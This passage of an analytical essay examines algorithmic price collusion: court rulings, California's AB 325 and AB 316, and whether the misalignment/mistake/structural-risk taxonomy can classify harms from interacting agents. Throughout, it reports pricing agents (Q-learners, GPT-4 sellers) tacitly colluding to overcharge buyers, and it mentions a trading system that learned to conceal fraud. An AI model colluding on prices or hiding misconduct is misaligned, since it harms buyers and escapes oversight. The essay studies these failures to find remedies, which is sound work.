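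On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reinstated the Atlantic City case. According to the guests' complaint, the hotels sent Cendyn's software their current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, the software processed these together with competitors' data, and Cendyn's clients charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. The judges decided only that these allegations, if true, could support a finding of conspiracy. The guests still have to prove them in the lower court. The two courts may have ruled differently more because the allegations differed than because they read the law differently. Kully and Kadoura note that the Las Vegas guests had not alleged that the hotels shared confidential information through the software. In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, the lawyers Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) think the July ruling could lead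 to Supreme Court review.

Part of the Third Circuit's reasoning is open to question. The hotels had kept their rates up in conditions where competitors would usually cut them, and the judges said "we can think of no other explanation" than collusion. The experiments with independent pricing agents suggest another explanation, though it is less persuasive if the hotels really did pool their data. But if courts infer an agreement from high prices alone, they could punish firms for an outcome that neither the firms nor their software had recognized.

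### Travel agencies and an unread message

European law also prohibits "concerted practices", which are forms of coordination that don't require a full agreement. The leading case on software is Eturas, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in January 2016. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment. The company Eturas ran a booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. On 27 August 2009, its administrator sent at least two of them a message through the system, announcing that online discounts would be capped at 3% from 2 p.m. that day. The software then applied the cap, though an agency could still offer a bigger discount by taking extra technical steps.

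Lithuania's competition authority found 30 agencies liable because they had not objected and could reasonably assume that the others would limit their discounts too. Some agencies said they had never received or read the message. The Court of Justice ruled that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part, unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the practice, or rebutted the presumption with other evidence, such as regularly giving discounts above the cap. But a court could not conclude that an agency ought to have known about the message just because the administrator had sent it.

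The test in Eturas is awareness, so an agency isn't liable merely because it could have foreseen the coordination. If a court can't establish that an agency knew about the message, it can't infer tacit agreement from the cap in the software alone and needs other objective and consistent evidence. The Eturas court also said that agencies must have a realistic chance to prove their ignorance, for example by showing that they never looked at that part of the system.

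This protects an agency whose software changed without its knowledge, but it also gives firms some reason not to look. If an agency's AI assistant had opened the message but its staff had not, a court would have to decide whether the agency was aware of it, which the judgment doesn't settle. The judgment also doesn't help buyers when pricing agents coordinate without any message.

### Two California laws

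California changed its laws on pricing software and AI liability, effective 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) amends the state's main antitrust law to cover a "common pricing algorithm", which is any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The data can be public, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends.

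AB 325 makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because a plaintiff only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the sellers acted independently. This matters for pricing agents, whose owners can nearly always say that they acted independently. But the plaintiff must still prove a conspiracy or coercion to win. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith describe this in *AB 325 and SB 763* as the same prohibited conduct with a lower pleading standard.

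The law also doesn't cover much of what the experiments found. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, points out that the law doesn't affect businesses that develop or use their own proprietary pricing tools, so it doesn't apply to two shops with separate Q-learners. Two shops that separately instruct the same language model are a harder case. The definition might cover the model if it uses competitors' prices, but neither shop has conspired with or coerced the other.

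The second law, AB 316, bars one defense to civil claims. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). The defendant may still present evidence about causation, about whether the harm was foreseeable, and about the fault of others, so AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable automatically. The owner of a pricing agent can't defend against a claim by saying that the agent chose the price, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do with a competitor's agent. The published experiments could become evidence on that question.

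When the governor signed AB 316, its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, spoke of chatbots that had coaxed children into harming themselves (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Anita Srinivasan, writing in 2026 on a law journal's website, argues that AB 316 and the EU's AI Act are both designed for cases like these, in which a single system harms someone directly. She imagines one company's agent handing part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. If their interaction causes a harm, she says, AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defense. Its wording seems to deny the defense to all three, since each developed a system that allegedly contributed. It is harder to decide how much each should pay, especially when the firm that started the task may not know which other agents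 took part.

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record every time one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She also wants rules for dividing liability, perhaps by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The records would help when a chain of agents works on one task, but would do little for a market like the one for the book about flies. There, profnath and bordeebook never handed each other anything, and the only trace of their interaction was on the public price page.

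## Whether the knowledge-based line can classify these harms

A court can make the owner of a pricing agent pay for overcharging without deciding whether the agent was misaligned. Google DeepMind's researchers can't skip that question, because they choose remedies by it. Under the knowledge-based line, a harm that the developer did not intend is misalignment if the AI system knew it was causing it, and a mistake if the system did not know. A short argument suggests that this line can't classify a harm that several agents cause together and none of them represents:

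1. The line asks what one AI system knew.
2. In these cases, no AI system knew about the harm.
3. So no system caused the harm knowingly, and it is not misalignment.
4. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs by one system that directly causes harm.
5. These harms come from the outputs of several systems, often over a long time.
6. So the harm is often not a mistake either.

There is good evidence that the line is about one system. Shah and colleagues refer to "the AI system" in both definitions and treat misalignment as a property of a model that someone can assess by examining that model. The claim that no system knew about the harm is secure for repricing programs and Q-learners, which are simple enough to check completely, but less secure for language models, which may have information that nobody has found.

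The step from "no system knew" to "not misalignment" is weaker. It holds if "knowingly" means that the system had information about the harm. But under the paper's more precise definition, a system is misaligned if the harm has a cause in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse. A system can meet that definition without having any information about the harm.

The claim that these harms don't come from a short sequence of outputs fits the overdrawn energy supply in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand and does little damage by itself, so no short sequence is the mistake.

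Defenders of the paper could reply that harms from the interaction of several AI systems are structural risks. The paper gives three tests for structural risk, and whether all of these harms qualify depends on which test one applies.

### Four cases under six definitions

Four cases can test the definitions. In the first, two Q-learning sellers hold their prices at about $1.78, above the competitive price of $1.47. In the second, two GPT-4 sellers also keep their prices above the competitive level, and write that they want to avoid a price war. The third is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, and the fourth is the price spiral of the book *The Making of a Fly*.

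Shah and colleagues do not discuss these cases in their account of the four areas. The verdicts below are inferences from their wording, and someone who interprets it differently could dispute several of them.

| Definition | Q-learning sellers | GPT-4 sellers | Flash crash | Book about flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm | No | Probably not | No sign of it | No |
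| Misalignment: the harm has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse | Yes, if they would object to the reward | Yes, if they would object to avoiding price wars | Doubtful, as the shortage of buyers lay outside the programs | Doubtful, as neither program contained the growth rate |
| Mistake: a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm | No | No | No, as no single program directly caused it | No, as neither program caused it alone |
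| Structural risk: changing one person or system would not have prevented it | No | Depends on the change | Yes for most traders, disputed for the fund | No |
| Structural risk: no single agent is at fault | Yes, unless an owner should have checked | Yes, unless an owner should have checked | Probably | Yes, unless leaving out a price ceiling was a fault |
| Structural risk: nobody intends it and there is plenty of time to counteract it | Yes, unless an owner wants high prices | Yes, unless an owner wants high prices | No | Yes |

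The GPT-4 sellers come closest to causing harm knowingly, but nothing they wrote connected their own prices with harm to buyers. If a probe found such a connection in a similar model, the classification would change for that model.

The test of fault fits all four cases best, but it depends on what the agents' owners should have done rather than on the agents themselves. The other definitions have four problems.

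### When one seller could have stopped it

When several agents jointly produce a harm, no single agent's actions would have been enough to cause it. For structural risks, the paper's summary instead requires that changing one agent would not have been enough to prevent the harm. Suppose a harm occurs whenever at least k agents behave in a certain way, and n agents do so. No agent can cause the harm alone if k is 2 or more, and none can prevent it alone if n is larger than k, because at least k agents would still behave that way after one changed.

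At the lake with a hundred fishermen, k is 10. If 50 of them overfish, none of the 50 can save the fish by holding back alone, so the harm passes the test. For the two download shops, k and n are both 2. Either owner could have prevented the overcharging by going back to $4, so the harm fails the test. The price spiral for the book about flies also fails, because a ceiling in either program would have stopped it.

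Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that this happens in real markets. Assad and colleagues found that competing stations gained from pricing software only if all of them adopted it. An earlier working paper by Assad estimated that margins rose 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted it, and did not change where only one did. A single station that kept its old way of setting prices may therefore have protected nearby drivers from higher prices.

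Changing one seller doesn't always solve the problem. When Keppo and colleagues replaced one of two patient agents with an agent that valued only current profits, the increase above the competitive price fell by just over half. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which high prices persist even though one of two sellers uses a no-regret strategy, which over time earns on average at least about as much as the best fixed price would have. The verdict for the GPT-4 sellers therefore depends on which change an investigator imagines, and Shah and colleagues don't specify one.

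When the only people who can apply a remedy profit from not applying it, the remedy may have to come from a rule that binds them all. A defender of the test could therefore be wrong to say that it is working as it should because no new institution is needed if one owner can end the harm.

### Too fast for one area, too collective for another

On 6 May 2010, the E-mini price fell for 13 minutes. That was long enough for an automatic safeguard to react, but hardly long enough for a person to. The crash therefore fails the structural test that requires plenty of time to counteract the cause.

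The crash was short enough to count as a mistake, since the wider social and technical context barely changed while it lasted. But a mistake also requires a system whose outputs directly caused the harm. The fund's program is the best candidate, yet it apparently kept selling, even faster than before, while the price recovered.

One could argue that the crash was still a structural risk because the requirement concerns how long the cause lasts, not how long the harm lasts. The fast traders' programs had behaved in much the same way on the three previous days, so part of the cause was in place well before that afternoon. But almost any harm has causes that began before it did. The AI system that suggested putting glue on pizza had learned from text that people wrote over many years. If slow causes are enough, that suggestion was a structural risk too, and the requirement no longer separates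 structural risks from mistakes.

### A reward for profit and nothing else

Shah and colleagues list incorrect training inputs, such as a faulty reward function, among the intrinsic reasons. Rewarding a Q-learner for its own profit contributes to the high prices, and a designer who wanted customers to pay competitive prices would presumably not endorse that reward. On this reading, the Q-learner is misaligned even though its table doesn't represent buyers.

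But the reward doesn't produce high prices on its own. Agents with the same reward charged close to the competitive price if they had no memory, and trained agents charged much less when matched with agents they hadn't trained with. The share-trading system that learned to hide its fraud is different, because its reward favored undetected fraud regardless of who else was in the market.

So part of the cause lies in the other agent, which may or may not count as part of the environment. In the experiments, the two agents learned together, which arguably makes each of them part of the other's training process. Suppose instead that each shop trains its agent in a private simulation and freezes it before putting it on the market. The rival's agent is then outside both the system and its training. Even if both pairs of agents charge buyers the same $1.78, the case for calling the agents misaligned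 is stronger for the pair that learned together.

Classifying the Q-learner as misaligned would be useful in practice because it would direct the developer's attention to the reward, which the developer can change. But the classification would then depend entirely on how the agent came to behave as it does, rather than on what it knows in any ordinary sense.

### Harm that the firm welcomes

Misalignment and mistakes both depend on what the developer wanted. Suppose the owners of the two download shops wrote their own software and are delighted to discover that it has raised prices by 50%. The outcome doesn't go against the developers' intent, so it is neither misalignment nor a mistake. It isn't misuse, because that requires a user who acts against the developer's wishes. If the owners keep the agents running for the sake of the high prices, they now intend the outcome, so it isn't a structural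 risk under the test of intention and time. It also fails the other two structural tests, because either owner could end it and both are at fault. The harm therefore belongs to none of the four areas, even though customers pay the same $6 they would pay if the owners were horrified.

Many shops will rent an agent instead of writing one, so several people's intentions could count. A merchant may welcome prices that the model's developer would not. ChatGPT, for example, refused to help with collusion when Fish and colleagues asked. Critch and Russell (2023) point out in *TASRA* that there may be no well-defined "creator's intent" when several AI systems are involved and their builders had different objectives.

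The abstract of *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines misalignment as the pursuit of outcomes that conflict with human values, "irrespective of developer intentions", which avoids the question of whose intentions matter. Overcharging could then count as misalignment even if the firm is happy with it. But the paper later describes misaligned systems as pursuing goals that differ from human intentions, which raises the question again. Appealing to values doesn't settle it either, because buyers and sellers want different prices.

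### What the four areas are for

These difficulties would damage a complete classification, but Shah and colleagues write that "this is not a categorization". They grouped harms by remedy, with severe harm to humanity in mind, and set structural risks aside. They were not trying to settle cases like the overpriced download.

They also think their work is relevant to structural risks. If developers can train a model towards any target they choose, regulators can require models to follow even loosely worded rules. For example, a competition authority could require pricing agents to set prices without trying to influence their rivals' future prices. That rule would be pointless unless developers knew how to train an agent to follow it.

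It is fairer to judge the line by the remedies it leads people to, and for collective harms these can be the wrong ones. If an agent didn't know about a harm, the line suggests a mistake, and the usual remedies for mistakes are a more capable system or better information. Better information could backfire with pricing agents, because Bichler and colleagues' agents were better at keeping prices high when they received more of it. Hammond and colleagues expect better AI to reduce failures between agents that share a goal, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as capabilities improve.

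Other remedies for mistakes suit collective harms well. One is what Shah and colleagues call a "shield", a safety check on each action before it takes effect. The price ceiling that would have stopped the book spiral is a shield, and so is a limit on an agent's trades. A shield works whether the agent is ignorant, biased or dishonest.

The argument therefore succeeds against anyone who uses the line to sort all unintended AI harms into two kinds, such as an investigator who must choose one on an incident form. It is a much weaker objection to the paper, which never claimed that the two kinds cover every case. A practical danger remains, because a developer could examine a pricing agent, correctly find that it has no hidden goal and no information about any harm, and conclude that it is safe to use in a market where it will help to overcharge buyers.

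### Four repairs

There are at least four ways to deal with the harms that the knowledge-based line leaves out. The remedies in this table are again inferences, chosen to show how these approaches differ in practice.

| Repair | Remedy for two Q-learning shops | Remedy for a flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| Accept structural risk as the home for these harms | Competition rules that cover independent pricing agents | Trading pauses that apply to the whole market |
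| Treat the group as the system | Test the two agents together | Simulate many firms' programs together |
| Replace "knew" with "should have known" | Each shop tests its agent and checks its margins | Each firm limits its own orders |
| Sort by who can act | Either shop caps its price, or a legislature steps in | The exchange pauses trading |

### Accepting structural risk as the home

The term "structural risk" comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most people divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before a harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system failing. They wanted analysts to also ask how AI changes the situations in which people compete, and how competition affects the way people build AI.

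One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that system off. They feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineering might have helped, but so might changing what the company rewarded.

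Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that, in many situations, changing one agent's behavior would not change the level of risk much. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow. Dafoe later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, whose summary turns this assumption into a condition that a harm must meet, so harms with only two participants fail it.

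A similar test of fault also appeared earlier, in a discussion below Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). Rohin Shah wrote there that "structural" suggested to him that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong", which is close to the wording in the DeepMind paper's diagram two years later.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, argues that structural risk is a perspective, not a fixed list of risks. Anyone can take a structural view of an accident or a case of misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. If this is right, we can take a structural view of the duopoly and the flash crash without first testing whether they qualify, as long as looking at incentives and market rules helps to explain them.

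The remedy is therefore collective. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for norms and institutions, which they say require a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish violations. Stock exchanges already have most of this, so the approach suits flash crashes. It suits two overpriced download shops less well, because a legislature might need years to solve a problem that one owner could solve in an afternoon. Relying on a collective remedy also gives AI developers a reason to treat the problem as someone else's responsibility.

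### Treating the group as the system

If no agent knew about the harm, perhaps the line should depend on what the group knew. Several papers from 2026 support the broader idea of assessing groups. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an agent can match its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics. Großmann concludes that alignment has to be established again at each level of organisation, because it doesn't carry over from the parts to the whole. He admits, though, that the studies he cites don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

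*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses methods from statistical physics to predict when a population of agents will get stuck in a misaligned state. It identifies tipping points at which a small number of hostile agents can shift the whole population into misalignment that persists after the manipulation stops. Testing one agent wouldn't reveal such a tipping point, so the paper calls for testing populations.

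Testing agents together is good advice whether or not they count as one system, but counting them as one does little to settle whether they knew about the harm. The combined tables of two Q-learning agents would still contain nothing about buyers, so the pair would not have known about the harm either. It is also strange to say that a group "knew" something when it has no way to form a view. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) asks when it makes sense to treat a group as a unified agent, partly because simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals of its own. Two competing shops don't obviously form one, and they have no common developer whose intent the outcome could violate.

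The repair works much better when one organisation runs all the agents. Shah and colleagues already count a related failure as a mistake. When an AI system divides a problem into nested parts, the process solving one part may lack the goals and constraints of the whole, and the process combining the solutions may lack information about how the others reached them. They compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which senior managers did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough. The Claude teams that wrote the sepsis program fit this description. Their operator could decide what counted as a harmful result and make one agent responsible for the whole program.

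### Asking what someone should have known

A third repair keeps the emphasis on knowledge but lowers the standard. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing a scale from the law, and it can be applied to the owner of a pricing agent:

| Level | Meaning | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the result | Installs the agent in order to overcharge |
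| Oblique intent | Knows it will be a side effect | Wants to save staff time, but knows prices will become too high |
| Recklessness | Knows there is a chance of it | Has read the experiments and doesn't check |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance | Could easily have learned of the experiments but never looked |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Has no reasonable way to foresee the problem |

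In April 2011, the owner of bordeebook could plausibly have claimed an accident, but that claim would have been less convincing after Eisen published his discovery.

Krueger objects to the word "accident" for AI disasters because it suggests that nobody could have predicted them, when people may have failed to take an obvious risk seriously. Seb Farquhar, later a core contributor to the DeepMind paper, took Krueger to mean that harms from negligence fall between accidents and misuse. The paper's four areas don't include a separate one for negligence.

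Economists have proposed a test for pricing agents that could make "should have known" more precise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes the test, which is based on "swap regret". For each price its algorithm charged, a seller checks whether it would have earned more by charging some other price every time instead, with the rival's prices unchanged. If every algorithm in the market has almost no swap regret, prices will be competitive.

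Suppose both download shops have charged $6 for 100 days. Shop A earned $36 a day, but it would have earned $40.50 at $4.50, so its regret is at least $4.50 a day and it fails the test. If both shops had charged $4, no other price would have earned shop A more, and it would have passed. The owner needs the rival's past prices to run the test, but not the rival's program.

The owner also needs a good estimate of how customers respond to price, and the test could go wrong if that estimate is bad. If the shop makes the error Baek and colleagues describe, its estimate will show that $6 is already its best price. The owner would then calculate no regret and pass the shop, while an outside auditor with better data might fail it.

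Failing the test doesn't prove collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an argument by the computer scientist Jason Hartline that some high prices come from one firm's uncompetitive behavior rather than from anything the firms sustain together. That distinction matters to a court that has to find an agreement, but not to an owner who only wants to know whether the agent needs fixing.

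### Sorting by accountability, goals or cause

The last repair is to sort harms mainly by accountability instead of knowledge, as Critch and Russell do in a decision tree for society-scale harm. The first question is whether one unified group, such as a company, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". If so, the remaining questions are whether the group expected a major effect on society, anticipated harm, intended harm, or was acting for a state. The answers lead to five further types, from a product whose influence was bigger than expected to weapons built by governments.

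Critch and Russell place the 2010 flash crash in Type 1, because algorithms from many companies interacted and nobody in particular was responsible. They recommend new norms of behavior for the agents, supported by regulators who plan ahead. Every harm has a place in their tree, but they don't consider that sufficient. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it wouldn't be useful.

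The tree can separate cases that look the same to a buyer. Two shops that each built a Q-learner belong in Type 1, but two shops that rent GPT-4 might not, since one company created the model they both use. The next questions would then be what OpenAI expected and what it anticipated, so the classification would again depend on knowledge, though people's knowledge rather than the agents'.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents have the same goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation where the agents ought to compete. Both pairs of pricing agents count as colluding, although Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to ascribe intent to simple algorithms.

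Their other cases fit the classification less neatly. They list the flash crash under two risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, but not under any of the three kinds of failure. They mention the book about flies in a footnote to their discussion of collusion in markets. But neither seller gained from a price that nobody would pay, so the case seems closer to their definition of conflict, which includes any outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off.

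This approach has the advantage of suggesting different remedies for different failures. Agents that miscoordinate may need a way to communicate, but communication could help sellers collude. For collusion, Hammond and colleagues cite research that limited sellers to a coarser set of prices, which can make coordination harder.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorts them by entity (whether a human or an AI system caused the risk), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By these criteria, the Q-learning sellers, the flash crash and the book about flies could all have the same label: caused by AI, unintentional, after deployment. The GPT-4 sellers expected high prices to last if they avoided a price war, so the harm they caused might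 count as intentional, but only if the definition includes an AI system's own expectations.

The repository has a third option for the entity, "other", which covers interaction between humans and AI as well as unclear cases. It has no separate option for several AI systems acting together. Slattery and colleagues accept that assigning a risk to one source simplifies how harms arise. Their second classification, by type of harm, includes multi-agent risks, which they found in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed.

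Reid and colleagues ask the more practical question of who governs the agents. In their "singular" tier, one organisation controls every agent. In the "federated" tier, several organisations have accepted common rules, and in "open environments" there is no central authority. They developed these tiers for language-model agents, but the tiers suit older programs too. An exchange can pause trading for all its members, and Amazon could have capped the price of the book about flies. Two shops with separate websites have no authority above them except the law, so one of the owners or a legislature has to provide the remedy.

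Of these alternatives, this one leads most directly to someone who can do something about the harm. What the agents know can be considered later, to help decide whether they are worth inspecting. A probe of a language model that sets prices might find a prediction of how the rival will respond to a price cut. An inspector who opened profnath's program would presumably find little besides the number 0.9983.
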